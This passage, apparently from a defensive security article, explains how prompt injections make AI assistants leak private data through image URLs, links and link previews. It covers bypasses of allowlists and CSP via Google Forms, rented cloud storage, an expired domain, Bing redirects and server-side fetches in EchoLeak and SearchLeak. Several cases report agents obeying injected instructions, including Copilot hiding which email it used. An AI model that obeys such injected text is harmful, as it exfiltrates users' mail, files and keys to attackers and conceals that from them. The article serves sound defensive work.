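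Claude's iPhone app had a similar leak. Willison (2024) quotes a researcher whose report led Anthropic to fix it in December 2024, and who says the fault often exists in mobile apps. A vendor could avoid such gaps if its server removed addresses that are not on the allowlist before sending the answer. An application with no code for the check would then be safe by default, but the server would have to parse Markdown the same way every application does.

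In a press report that cur.at reproduces, Rehberger argues that outsiders can test a CSP more easily than a server-side check, because anyone can read a site's policy, while the rules behind ChatGPT's check were unknown. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, he describes two images on one host whose addresses differed by a single letter. ChatGPT displayed one and refused the other, and he couldn't tell why.

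### When a messaging app displays the answer

People now talk to assistants inside Slack, Telegram, Teams and Discord, whose link previews can leak data without a click. Checks in the assistant's own interface don't apply there. The request for the preview usually comes from the messaging company's servers, so the user's browser can't block it.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* tested this with a public website that logged every preview request it received. Visitors could have their own agents post a link to the site, then see what it had logged. OpenClaw, a popular self-hosted agent that people use through chat apps, leaked data by default when connected to Telegram. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also names Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Because visitors chose which combinations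 to try, the results can identify risky pairs of agent and app but not how common they are.

Link previews are easy to turn off for anyone who knows the setting exists. OpenClaw needs one line in its configuration file for Telegram. In Slack the setting applies to one message at a time, as Willison (2024) relays in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, so data can leak again if any part of an agent posts without it. PromptArmor would like messaging companies to let people turn previews off for a whole channel, so that the service fetching the links would enforce the rule. Users would lose the title and thumbnail under each link, which matters little in a channel where an agent posts most of the messages.

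Email can leak data in the same way. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Copilot Cowork agent asks before it sends an email or posts in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison (2026) publicised in May, found that the agent did not ask when the recipient was the user. These messages could contain external images, which loaded later, when the user opened the message. Copilot Cowork could also obtain download links that work without a login, so one leaked link could give the attacker a whole file.

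### What it costs to do without a list

A vendor can refuse to display outside images, as Google does in Gemini, whose sanitizer doesn't render external image addresses. This rule needs no maintenance, but users lose maps, product photographs and charts from the pages that an answer cites. Links still work, and they can also leak data. Checkmarx, a software security firm, reported on 5 October 2025 that an injection could make Gemini write a link carrying private data. Google closed the report four days later as infeasible to fix. Gemini does remove links that Google's Safe Browsing service knows to be malicious, but, as Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* points out, an attacker can register a new domain that no such service has seen. Removing all links would prevent this leak, but it would also remove the citations that let users check an answer.

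Checkmarx also reported an image leak in Microsoft's Copilot Chat, but Microsoft declined to treat it as a vulnerability. Microsoft replied in November 2025 that the attack required several non-default actions by the user, did not work reliably, and came with warnings. Yet it had fixed the leak in Bing Chat two years earlier. In Microsoft's view, developers who use a coding assistant accept some risk from the code they open, while readers of a chatbot's answer do not.

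The second alternative keeps the images but has the vendor's server fetch each one and pass on a copy. The browser then contacts only the vendor, so its image allowlist can be very short. GitHub runs an image proxy of this kind. The outside host no longer receives the user's network address, but it still receives the full URL, including any account number in it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes how Bing's image search leaked data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through such a server-side fetch. Copying therefore protects against exfiltration only if the server also restricts which addresses it fetches. The vendor pays for the traffic, users wait slightly longer, and images that need the user's own login don't appear.

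The third alternative is to ask the user before loading each outside image. PromptArmor recommends that HuggingChat do this and show the image's full address, in addition to adding a CSP. Asking allows images from any host but interrupts the user for each one, and a user who has approved thirty harmless images is unlikely to study the next address. Even a user who does study it may not recognize an account number encoded in a long URL. The 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot put the data in invisible characters, so a prompt would have to display those characters in a visible form.

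The prompt asking users to approve an outside address also has to appear before the browser sends a request there. Notion, a program for shared documents, has an assistant that could edit a page, and it asked users whether they trusted an outside address in the edit. By then Notion had already saved the edit and the browser had already requested the image, so the data leaked even if the user said no, according to hapticpaper's *Notion AI*, a summary of PromptArmor's finding. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* reports that the first disclosure stalled with the outside firm that screens Notion's bug reports. After Notion learned of the fault, it confirmed a fix by 8 January 2026.

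## Allowed hosts whose contents or logs an attacker can read

An entry on an egress allowlist is safe only if nobody except the company that runs the host can learn what the assistant sends there. Developers usually add a host because a reputable company runs it, but many large hosts don't meet this condition because they store and publish material for anyone who opens an account.

Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* gives three conditions for a leak past an allowlist. The attacker needs a host that the check accepts, a way to send data to it in a GET request (the request a browser normally uses to fetch a page or an image), and a way to see what the host received, for instance in a log. The developer controls only which hosts are on the list, while each host's operator decides what happens to a request and who may see the records,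 and can change either without knowing that an assistant depends on the host.

### Image requests that submit a form

The email assistant Superhuman AI had a CSP that blocked images from unknown hosts but allowed docs.google.com. That host also serves Google Forms, where anyone can create a questionnaire and read the responses. A link to a form can include prefilled answers, and opening it can submit them immediately.

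PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack that used a Google Form to get past an allowlist. An injected email got the assistant to write an image whose address was a link to the attacker's form, pre-filled with the user's emails. Browsers use the same type of request to load an image as to open a link. The browser sent the request because docs.google.com was on the allowlist, and Google recorded the emails as a form response.

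A website can accept submitted data through a GET request, although by convention GET only retrieves something and browsers submit data with POST. A developer who relied on that convention could reasonably have thought docs.google.com harmless as a source of images, since outsiders can't read Google's server logs. The CSP directive for forms, form-action, didn't apply because the browser was loading an image.

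PromptArmor extracted the full contents of several emails in a single answer and, in another test, parts of more than 40 emails. The user only had to ask for a summary of recent mail and never opened the malicious message.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on the night of Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and released a first fix on Tuesday. More patches followed on 18 December and, after further findings, on 11 January 2026, the day before publication. PromptArmor praises this response but doesn't describe the patches, so it isn't clear whether docs.google.com came off the list. Removing it would not have been enough, because the assistant could open any address when it searched the web. An injection could use this to send the emails straight to the attacker's server, without an image or a listed host. The company's newer agent, Superhuman Go,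 also displayed images from the attacker's domain.

The same form trick worked a few months later on Codex, OpenAI's agent. According to PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, a user asked Codex to triage some email, and an injection in one message made it submit the contents of others to a Google Form. PromptArmor reported this to OpenAI on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time PromptArmor published a month later. The disclosure doesn't mention an allowlist, so Codex may have loaded images from anywhere. In that case, the attacker would have needed the form only to avoid running a server.

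Willison has followed these attacks since 2022 but didn't know about the form route until the Superhuman case. He said so in a reply to turnsout (2026), a Hacker News commenter, and added that it is hard to write an allowlist with no surprise exfiltration routes. Google Forms is popular, and its pre-filled links are a public feature. Less familiar hosts presumably have similar features that nobody has looked for yet.

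### Rented space with its own logs

An entry such as *.cloudfront.net lets files load from any customer of CloudFront, Amazon's network for delivering files quickly, because customers get names under that domain. Customers can log the requests for their files.

In 2023, the CSP of Writer.com, a writing assistant for businesses, allowed images from CloudFront. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023) describes a test in which a user uploaded a file of client data, with invented Social Security numbers, revenue figures and salaries, and added a web page as a source for a report. Hidden text on the page made the assistant add an image to its answer. The request for that image sent the whole file to PromptArmor's space on CloudFront, where it appeared in the logs.

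PromptArmor reported the flaw on 29 November, and Writer asked for more details the same day. On 5 December, Writer replied that this was not a security issue because real customer accounts didn't have access to any website. PromptArmor answered that paid accounts had the same flaw, heard nothing more, and published on 15 December. Four days later, it learned that Writer no longer displayed Markdown images or clickable links. This change also stopped a version of the attack in which a link carried uploaded files or earlier messages. But it removed two features for all users, and a narrower allowlist for images would have stopped this particular leak through images.

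OpenAI's server-side check on image addresses, called url_safe, had a similar gap. OpenAI hadn't published its rules, but researchers could test which addresses passed. In 2025, the security firm Zenity tried to extract API keys from a user's Google Drive, which ChatGPT can search if the user connects it. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, url_safe refused the first address, which was on a service for testing web requests, but accepted one on Azure Blob Storage, where Microsoft's customers can store files of any kind.

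Microsoft lets its storage customers log every request for their files, including the query parameters. Zenity stored a real picture there, so ChatGPT displayed it while the API keys arrived in Zenity's log. The user had uploaded a document for a summary and clicked nothing afterwards. A filter that checked whether the address led to a real image would have allowed it.

Rehberger reported the Azure route to OpenAI in October 2024, together with other hosts that passed the check. He published it in August 2025 with a demonstration in which a malicious document made ChatGPT send out the user's recent conversation history. In the preceding month he had asked OpenAI about a fix several times but got no update. He noticed that url_safe was no longer visible from the user's side, so OpenAI was evidently changing something. Zenity Labs reports no fix either.

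Rehberger had found two domains that url_safe accepted and where he could read the server logs: windows.net (which includes Azure Blob Storage) and apache.org. He asked OpenAI to restrict the check, publish the domains it accepts, and let business customers manage the list themselves. Attackers can already find accepted domains by trying addresses, as he and Zenity did, so a published list would help them less than it would help people who want to report a bad entry and don't have time to guess.

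Some allowlists for agents that browse have had the same weakness. The default browser allowlist in Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, included webhook.site. Willison points out that this site lets anyone create an address and watch the requests that reach it. Webhook.site is designed to record requests, whereas Azure Blob Storage is risky because of a feature for administrators. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* also mentions an allowlist for the web version of Codex that included azure.net, where anyone can rent a server.

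CloudFront and Azure Blob Storage give customers separate host names, so a developer who keeps pictures there can easily allow their own full host name instead of a wildcard. The browser then blocks pictures from an attacker's space, which has a different host name. This doesn't help a general chatbot that has to show pictures from all over the web.

### Strangers' programs under a company's own domain

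A company may feel safest allowing its own domain. The CSP for Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, allowed images from *.google.com and *.googleusercontent.com, among other places. In September 2023, Google had just given Bard access to users' email and documents. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how Rehberger, with ideas from the researchers Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake, got Bard to write an image that carried part of the conversation, but the CSP blocked the request to his server.

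Rehberger then looked for something under Google's domains that would record requests. He found Apps Script, which lets anyone write small programs that run on Google's machines, much like macros in an office document. Each program can have a web address on script.google.com. His program saved whatever arrived in the query to a Google document that he could read. At first it seemed that callers would have to log in, but a setting removed that requirement.

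An attacker could deliver the injection by sharing a Google document with the victim, who didn't have to accept it. The demonstration extracted the opening words of the conversation as soon as Bard read the document. Rehberger reported the problem on 19 September, and Google confirmed that it was fixed when he asked a month later. The CSP had not changed, and Bard still displayed images. He guessed that Google now filtered addresses to catch inserted data. If so, every Google service remained on the allowlist, and safety depended on the filter.

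Apps Script has its own host name, so Google could in principle have left it out by listing only the Google hosts that serve Bard's pictures. Superhuman had a harder problem, because Google documents and forms share one host name. A CSP entry with a path can separate them when the page requests an address directly, but the browser ignores the path after a redirect.

Google made a related mistake in Colab, its online notebook for programmers. Colab showed a confirmation page before it opened a link from an assistant's answer, but only if the link led outside Google. Embrace The Red reported in 2024 that links to Apps Script programs, which Google hosts but outsiders can write, therefore opened without a warning.

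### An expired domain for five dollars

Salesforce's Agentforce platform lets AI agents work on the records a company keeps of its customers and sales contacts. Companies can also put Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form on their websites to add prospective customers' details directly to those records. A stranger can therefore submit text that the agent will later read, including up to 42,000 characters in the form's description field.

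Noma Security found in July 2025 that Salesforce's Agentforce could leak other people's records through an image. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces the firm's disclosure, including the list of hosts from which Salesforce's content security policy (CSP) allowed images. The list had 22 host entries, 15 of them wildcards. One wildcard covered my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had expired. Noma bought the domain for $5 and set up a server that logged every request. It then submitted a lead that contained instructions for the agent. When an employee asked Agentforce to answer that lead's questions, the agent collected other leads' email addresses and put them in the URL of an image on Noma's domain.

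The browser loaded the image because it compares only domain names, which stay the same when the owner changes. Roth and colleagues had already found expired domains in the policies of ordinary websites. An attacker would first have to insert something into the page on those sites, whereas a public form was enough here.

The flaw affected any company that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on, and The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Noma extracted only email addresses in its test, but thought contact details, sales plans, internal messages and years of customer history were also at risk.

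Noma might not have needed to spend the $5. The list also contained *.amazonaws.com, where Amazon's storage customers get host names and can log requests, and *.cloudinary.com, which belongs to an image-hosting company. Nytro's copy of the disclosure doesn't mention a test of either, but the Amazon entry has the same weakness as *.cloudfront.net. The list also included *.vf.force.com, which *.force.com already covered, and four names ending in "-dev.com", possibly for development work. Salesforce had probably added entries for years without reviewing the old ones.

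Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July, three days after Noma sent it. It regained the domain and, according to Willison, audited and corrected the CSP. On 8 September it also began enforcing a list called Trusted URLs on its agents' output, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

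PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that Trusted URLs replaces every address that isn't on its list with a placeholder before the Agentforce chat displays an answer. It does this for links, images, and addresses inside HTML and stylesheets, so it also covers clicked links, which CSP can't block. The old wildcards in the CSP matter less when an attacker's address never reaches the page.

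Each customer's administrators now have to maintain this list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* notes that they must add every outside domain their agents need or risk disrupting the service. An administrator in a hurry will probably add too much. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators to add their outside data sources, and its sample entry is docs.google.com, the host through which Superhuman's emails leaked.

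An administrator who copies that entry so that the agent can link to the company's documents also allows links to a stranger's Google Form. An image might also be able to submit the form without a click, depending on the entry's CSP directives, which Salesforce's guide doesn't cover. PromptArmor advises administrators to leave img-src off unless they want images from that host, and to avoid wildcards that cover sites with user-generated content. Even with images off, the attacker needs only one click on a link that appears to lead to a company document.

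### An audit of five entries

The four failures can be turned into questions that a developer asks about each entry. Suppose a company runs an assistant for its staff at assistant.example.com. The assistant reads internal files and incoming email, and its image list has grown to five entries:

```
img-src 'self' https://maps.example.org https://*.storage.example.net https://office.example.net https://summer-sale.example
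```

The company's own server provides icons, a map provider supplies street maps, and rented cloud storage holds product photographs. Staff make charts in an online office suite. The last entry on the allowlist is the site of an old advertising campaign.

| Entry | Who can write there? | Who can read its logs? | Does a GET request store anything? | Who owns the name next year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
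| 'self' | The company's developers | Its administrators | Yes, the search page shows everyone the latest searches | The company |
| maps.example.org | The map provider | The map provider | Only its private logs | The map provider |
| *.storage.example.net | Any customer of the storage company | Each customer, for their own files | Yes, in customers' logs | The storage company, though customers' names can change hands |
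| office.example.net | Anyone with a free account | The suite's operator | Yes, responses to forms | The operator |
| summer-sale.example | An outside advertising agency | The agency | Nobody at the company knows | Whoever registers it, if nobody renews it in March |

The map provider's entry can stay. The provider would still receive any private data that an injection put in a map's address, so the company should check that the provider doesn't publish usage reports or fetch other addresses on request. A host that forwards requests can leak data even if its own logs are private.

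An injection could leak data through the company's own server by putting an account number into an image address that runs a search there. The number would then appear in the list of latest searches, which an outside attacker couldn't see but any employee or contractor could. The developers could remove the list, but a later feature may expose data in a similar way. It is safer to move the icons to a host that serves only pictures and to list that host in place of 'self'.

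For the storage company, the developers should replace the wildcard with the full name of their own storage space. They should also remove the entry if they close that account, since some storage companies let a new customer take a name that a former customer gave up. An attacker could then get a listed name without buying a domain.

The office suite has the same problem as docs.google.com, and allowing a narrower host name wouldn't separate its charts from its forms. The company can have staff export charts to the new picture host, but this takes a little more work and the charts won't update automatically. If staff won't accept that, the assistant can link to charts instead of displaying them, but the links need their own check because clicking one could also submit a form.

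The developers can delete the campaign's allowlist entry today, since the assistant has no reason to show pictures from last summer's sale. They could also ask someone to renew the domain every year, but the person who bought it may have left the company by March.

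## Allowed hosts that pass a request on

In the audit of five entries, the map provider could stay on the list only if it didn't fetch other addresses on request. A host that fetches other addresses, or redirects visitors to an outside address, can send data to an attacker's server even if outsiders can't store anything on the host or read its logs. A browser can block the redirect but not the host's own fetch.

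### Redirects and server-side fetches

Suppose an image allowlist contains only trusted.example. An injection makes the assistant write an image URL on that host that also contains the account number and the address of the attacker's server.

If trusted.example answers with a redirect, the browser makes the second request itself, so it can check the new address against the allowlist before sending anything there. CSP checks every address in a chain of redirects, but it ignores the path for those after the first.

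If trusted.example instead contacts the attacker's server from its own machines, the browser makes only one request, to a permitted host. The attacker's address appears in that request, but only as text in the path or query, and nothing identifies it to the browser as a destination.

| | Redirect | Server-side fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Who contacts the attacker's server | The user's browser | The allowed host |
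| Can the browser check the final address? | Yes, before the second request | No |
| Who can stop the leak | The browser, or any other program that follows the redirect | The operator of the allowed host, or whoever maintains the allowlist |
| Whose network address the attacker logs | The user's | The allowed host's |

Security specialists call the abuse of a server-side fetch "server-side request forgery." They usually worry about an outsider using a company's server to reach machines inside its network, and the standard precautions reflect this. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Reddy and Gujral (2025) advise services that fetch pages for others to block private network addresses and long redirect chains. A service that follows this advice can still leak the account number, because the attacker's server is an ordinary public machine.

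### Bing's tracking links and ChatGPT's check

Tenable tried to work out from the outside which addresses ChatGPT's server-side check, url_safe, would accept. According to Tenable's *HackedGPT*, the check considered the domain, any subdomain and parameters, and the conversation so far, but it always accepted addresses on bing.com.

Each Bing search result has its own bing.com address, a tracking link that redirects the visitor to the website. Any website in Bing's index, including one that an attacker has just set up, therefore has an address that url_safe accepted. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) describes this as "essentially an open redirect as a service". An open redirect is an address on a trusted site that sends visitors to a destination an outsider has chosen.

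Outsiders can't alter the tracking links, so an injection couldn't add an account number to one. Tenable got around this by having Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT then displayed images from the tracking links to several of these pages, and the order of the requests spelled out the data. This is slow, since every letter needs its own image, but it is enough for a password or a name. Fixed addresses can therefore leak data if the attacker prepares several and the model chooses among them.

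In one demonstration, the user asked ChatGPT to summarise a blog post, and a reader's comment under the post contained the injection. ChatGPT gives web pages to a separate model that has no access to the user's memories. But that model's answer becomes part of the conversation, and ChatGPT obeyed instructions that the injection had placed in the answer. After the user's next message, ChatGPT displayed the images and Tenable's server received private information. In another demonstration, the injection changed ChatGPT's stored memories, so the leak continued in later conversations.

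The check failed because it examined only the first address. OpenAI's server approved a bing.com link, and nothing stopped the browser from following the redirect to Tenable's site. If the browser had applied an image allowlist that included bing.com but not Tenable's site, it would have blocked the second request. Bing would still have learned which tracking links the browser had opened, but Tenable would have received nothing.

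CSP doesn't cover clicked links, and Tenable used the same bypass to end a summary with a link to a malicious site. The application or its server has to find out where a link redirects, and Reddy and Gujral recommend that it do so before displaying the link. It has to check each address in the redirect chain against the allowlist before requesting it. If it follows the whole chain first, it sends the data to the attacker itself.

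Checking a link in advance is also weaker than checking in the program that makes the real request, because a server can respond differently to the two. Tenable's test site varied its responses for another purpose, serving its injection only when the visitor looked like OpenAI's browsing model. The owner of a short link can also change its destination after a check has approved it. This is less of a risk with Bing's tracking links, since Bing decides where they lead.

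Tenable sent OpenAI a full report on 10 December 2024 and had asked for updates six times by 4 March 2025. OpenAI had not released a fix when Tenable published its advisory. *HackedGPT*, from November 2025, says that OpenAI had worked with Tenable to fix some of its seven findings, but also shows the image leak working in ChatGPT 5, which OpenAI released that August. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, an advisory on a different fault, notes that OpenAI improved the check's behaviour but does not mention Bing. OpenAI later cited redirects on trusted sites as a reason not to rely on lists of domains.

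### EchoLeak and its way past three defences

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email people who do. Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, found that one such email could make Copilot send out any private material in its context. Aim Labs named the attack EchoLeak, and it is recorded as CVE-2025-32711.

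Aim calls EchoLeak a zero-click attack. The victim didn't have to open the email or click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Aim's researchers made that likely by writing a long email with sections on many ordinary office topics, such as leave and training new staff.

Microsoft had put three defences in the way. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how each one failed.

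Microsoft first ran a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections, to keep them from reaching the model. Aim wrote its instructions as if to the employee who received the email, and never mentioned an AI. Ravia thinks such classifiers lack good training data, since an injection can take almost any subject, tone or language. In this case the classifier may have had little to detect, because the same words can be a request to an employee or to an assistant.

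Next, Microsoft removed links and images with outside addresses from Copilot's answers. The filter missed those written with a label in place of the address. A user would still have had to click a link, so Aim turned to images.

Finally, the CSP on Copilot's page limited images to a list of hosts. The list that Ravia prints has 29 different entries, of which 11 are wildcards and 14 are repeated. It looks fairly sensible compared with Salesforce's list, since nearly all the entries are Microsoft services. Aim's own server was not on it. Ravia writes that a browser expecting an image won't follow a redirect. Browsers normally do, but CSP would have blocked a redirect to an unlisted host. Aim therefore needed a permitted host that would make the request to Aim's server itself.

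### From SharePoint to Teams

The researchers started with SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company websites and shared documents. Every SharePoint customer gets a name under sharepoint.com, and Copilot's list contained a wildcard for that domain, so an attacker could get an allowed address by becoming a customer. The obvious routes were already closed, because SharePoint no longer let developers put their own server-side code in a site or pass values from an address on to Microsoft's automation tool. The researchers then found a SharePoint function that fetches an outside page so that a site can embed something from it. SharePoint's servers made the request, so the browser's policy didn't apply.

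This completed the chain, but the function ran on the attacker's SharePoint site and worked only for someone with access to that site. The victim would have had to connect to their SharePoint account and accept an invitation to a site they had never heard of. Many people would ignore such an invitation.

A Microsoft Teams service, also under a domain on Copilot's list, fetches outside pages to prepare previews. It did this for any address in the request, and the user didn't have to accept or do anything first. SharePoint differs because each site belongs to a particular customer, which gives SharePoint a reason to check whether a visitor may see it. The preview service belongs to Microsoft and serves everyone, so it had no invitation to check.

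The Teams entry would have passed most of the audit in the previous section. Microsoft controls the domain, outsiders can't read its logs, and a company has good reasons to show pictures from Teams in an assistant that searches Teams. But the entry covered every function on every host under teams.microsoft.com, and one of those functions would send a request anywhere.

EchoLeak could also hide its origin. Copilot normally cites the documents it has used, but Aim's email contained an instruction not to mention that email, and Copilot followed it. A user who noticed a broken picture in the answer would not have known where to look for the cause.

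Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Fortune that Microsoft's defences failed because AI is so unpredictable and offers so many ways in. That explains why the classifier failed. The other two failures were a filter that missed a documented Markdown notation and an allowlist that included a host with a forwarding service. A web developer could have found either without any knowledge of language models.

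### Five months to a fix

Aim discovered the attack in January 2025, after about three months of studying how Copilot worked, and reported it to Microsoft. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June. Gruss considered five months very long for a flaw like this. He said the delay was partly because the flaw was new, so it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

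INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected and that they didn't need to do anything. It mentioned additional defensive measures but didn't say what else it had changed. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes the unusual links, and embedded images, from incoming outside content. They add that Microsoft's patches reportedly include options to stop Copilot from using messages from outside the company in some situations. Neither change concerns the Teams service, so it isn't clear whether that service still fetches addresses for anyone.

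Aim gave two accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers, says that companies could configure Copilot to ignore outside emails and that Copilot's default configuration put them at risk. If that setting worked as described, it would have kept Aim's email away from the model, but it would also have stopped Copilot from using customers' emails to answer employees' questions.

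### A table of defences without tests

Reddy and Gujral's case study includes a table rating eight defences against the steps of EchoLeak. The two columns relevant to allowlists cover the leak through a permitted host and the complete leak without a click.

| Defence | Leak through a permitted host | Complete leak without a click |
|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text as untrusted for the model | Not applicable | Fails |
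| Answering from internal sources unless asked otherwise | Not applicable | Fails |
| Limiting the format of the answer | Not applicable | Fails |
| List of permitted or forbidden URLs | Works | Works |
| Strict CSP | Works | Works |
| Signed media proxy | Works | Works |
| Human approval for external content | Not applicable | Works |
| Monitoring of outgoing data | Not applicable | Fails |

A signed media proxy is a server that fetches pictures for the application, but only from addresses that carry the application's digital signature and haven't expired.

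These ratings rest on judgement. According to the table's caption, they are theoretical and show what the authors expect. The authors later write that a tick means full coverage "in our tests", but in the limitations section they state that they neither reproduced the attack nor ran any experiments, and worked only from public material. Readers who see the table on its own could easily mistake the ratings for test results.

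Some of the ratings also look doubtful. The table rates answering from internal sources by default as failing to prevent the complete leak, but the text says that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses outside emails for questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, because the model can't follow instructions in an email it doesn't receive.

Whether the tick for a strict CSP is correct depends on what "strict" means. Reddy and Gujral recommend listing only the company's own hosts, without wildcards. Teams is Microsoft's own host, so a list with the full name of the machine that ran the preview service would have met their definition and still let the data out. The CSP would have stopped the leak only if whoever wrote the list had left that machine off, either because they knew what it did or because they happened not to need it.

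Human approval has a similar weakness. The case study's sample question is whether Copilot may fetch something from the attacker's site. But in EchoLeak, Copilot's page requested a picture from a Microsoft host, so a question based on the request's destination would have named Microsoft, and most people would have approved the request.

### SearchLeak

Ravia's list of permitted hosts, which Aim published in June 2025, also contained *.bing.com. On 15 June 2026, the data security company Varonis described an attack that used this entry. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) covers three faults in Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that finds emails, meetings and files.

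The attack began with a link to Copilot's real search page. The link contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions as well as search terms. Programs that block suspicious links were unlikely to block this one because the address belonged to Microsoft. The victim only had to click the link, and Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox with the victim's own permissions and put what it found into the address of an image.

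Microsoft's filter for this wrapped Copilot's answer in a code block so that the browser would show any HTML as plain text. But the filter ran only when the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image.

The CSP was still in place and would have blocked a direct request to Varonis's server. However, Bing lets people search with a picture by giving its address, and Bing's servers then fetch the picture for analysis. The browser sent Bing a search for a picture on Varonis's server, with the stolen text in the path of the picture's address. The policy allowed the request because it went to Bing, and Bing then fetched the address. Varonis could read the text in its own log.

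The test extracted an email's subject line. Companies often put one-time login codes in subject lines, and a thief can use a code until it expires. Varonis says the same method could have reached the text of emails, meeting notes and any file that Copilot had indexed for the victim.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) rates the flaw as critical and lists no known exploitation. The flaw's numerical score is only 6.5, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes the lower score to the click the attack needed. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated the flaw and customers don't need to do anything.

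The advisory doesn't say which of the three faults Microsoft repaired. Varonis stresses that the attack needed all of them, so repairing any one would have stopped SearchLeak. But if Microsoft repaired only the search link and the filter's timing, Bing would still forward data for anyone who found another way to get an image into an answer.

Microsoft's earlier fixes had not always carried over between its products. An earlier Varonis attack called Reprompt targeted the consumer version of Copilot with a link that contained instructions. The Next Web reports that Microsoft received the finding in August 2025 and patched the flaw in January 2026. Varonis was surprised that the technique also worked on the enterprise version, which is supposed to have stronger protection.

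Microsoft had learned from EchoLeak that an allowed host could fetch outside addresses, which gave it reason to check every other host on the allowlist for the same behaviour. Aim had to search through SharePoint and Teams to find the functions it used, whereas Bing publicly offers search by image URL.

A customer's security staff would have had trouble noticing the leak. Their network carried a request to Bing, which is normal in most offices, and Microsoft's servers sent the request to the attacker. The Bing request contained the outside address, but staff could have seen it only if their equipment could read encrypted traffic and someone had thought to look for one address inside another. Varonis advises them to watch for links to Copilot's search page that contain HTML or instructions about image addresses, which catches the start of this attack.

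### What the repairs break

Checking every address in a chain of redirects closes the gap that Tenable found. Browsers already do this for images on pages with a CSP. A phone app, or a server that fetches pictures for users, needs its own code to do so. Many programming libraries follow redirects automatically, so the developer has to switch that off and compare each new address with the allowlist before requesting it.

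This check breaks pictures that a listed host stores elsewhere. Suppose the company in the audit lists its picture host, and the host redirects every request to a storage company. The pictures disappear until someone adds the name of the company's storage space to the list. The same check on links breaks shortened addresses and the click counters that newsletters put in front of their links. It has no effect on a server-side fetch, where there is no redirect to check.

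Only the operator of the allowed host can fix a server-side fetch at its source, by refusing to fetch URLs that strangers supply. Bing would have to stop offering search by image URL, though people could still upload images. Teams would have to stop previewing outside pages, or preview only those from approved sites.

Bing could instead keep the feature but stop images in answers from triggering it. Browsers load images with GET requests, so Bing could accept image addresses only by POST, from its own search form. This would break links on other websites that start a search for a particular image. Requiring a login would help much less, because Copilot users are generally already signed in to Microsoft. In EchoLeak, SharePoint's access check added a step for the victim but didn't make the attack impossible.

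A signed media proxy fetches only images whose addresses the application has signed. If the application signs every image address in the model's answer, it signs the attacker's as well, just as a nonce would end up on the attacker's image. The application must sign only addresses that it obtained without the model's help, for example from a picture that an employee posted in a chat. The assistant then can't show a picture whose address exists only in its own answer. Because signatures expire, pictures in old conversations vanish unless the application signs them again.

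The assistant's vendor can always remove the entry from its list without waiting for the other company. Without the Bing entry, Copilot would lose its Bing pictures, which might annoy users more than the removal of an old advertising site. Often the vendor can instead replace a wildcard with the names of the hosts that serve pictures. If Bing keeps its pictures and its image search on different hosts, listing only the picture host would have stopped SearchLeak without removing any pictures. If they share a host, only a path in the CSP can separate them, and an open redirect on any listed host bypasses that path restriction.

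To decide which entries to remove, a developer has to know which hosts fetch addresses on request, and Varonis recommends reviewing the whole list for them. Likely candidates are hosts that offer link previews, web page translation, image resizing or file conversion, since each of these features fetches content from an address it is given. A developer can test a feature by giving it the address of a server they control and checking whether a request arrives. An entry like *.bing.com covers every present and future product under the domain, so testing would never be finished and it is quicker to replace the wildcard.

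## Allowing exact URLs instead of whole hosts

A developer who allows complete URLs instead of hosts doesn't have to test everything on a large domain. If an exact-URL rule permits one picture on Bing, an injection can't use Bing's image search, because the search has a different URL. It also can't add an account number to the picture's URL, because the longer URL isn't on the list.

CSP can't restrict requests to exact URLs, so the application or its server has to enforce the rule. A company whose assistant shows forty product photographs could list their URLs by hand. ChatGPT has to open pages from all over the web, so OpenAI uses a program to compile the list.

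### A list compiled by a crawler

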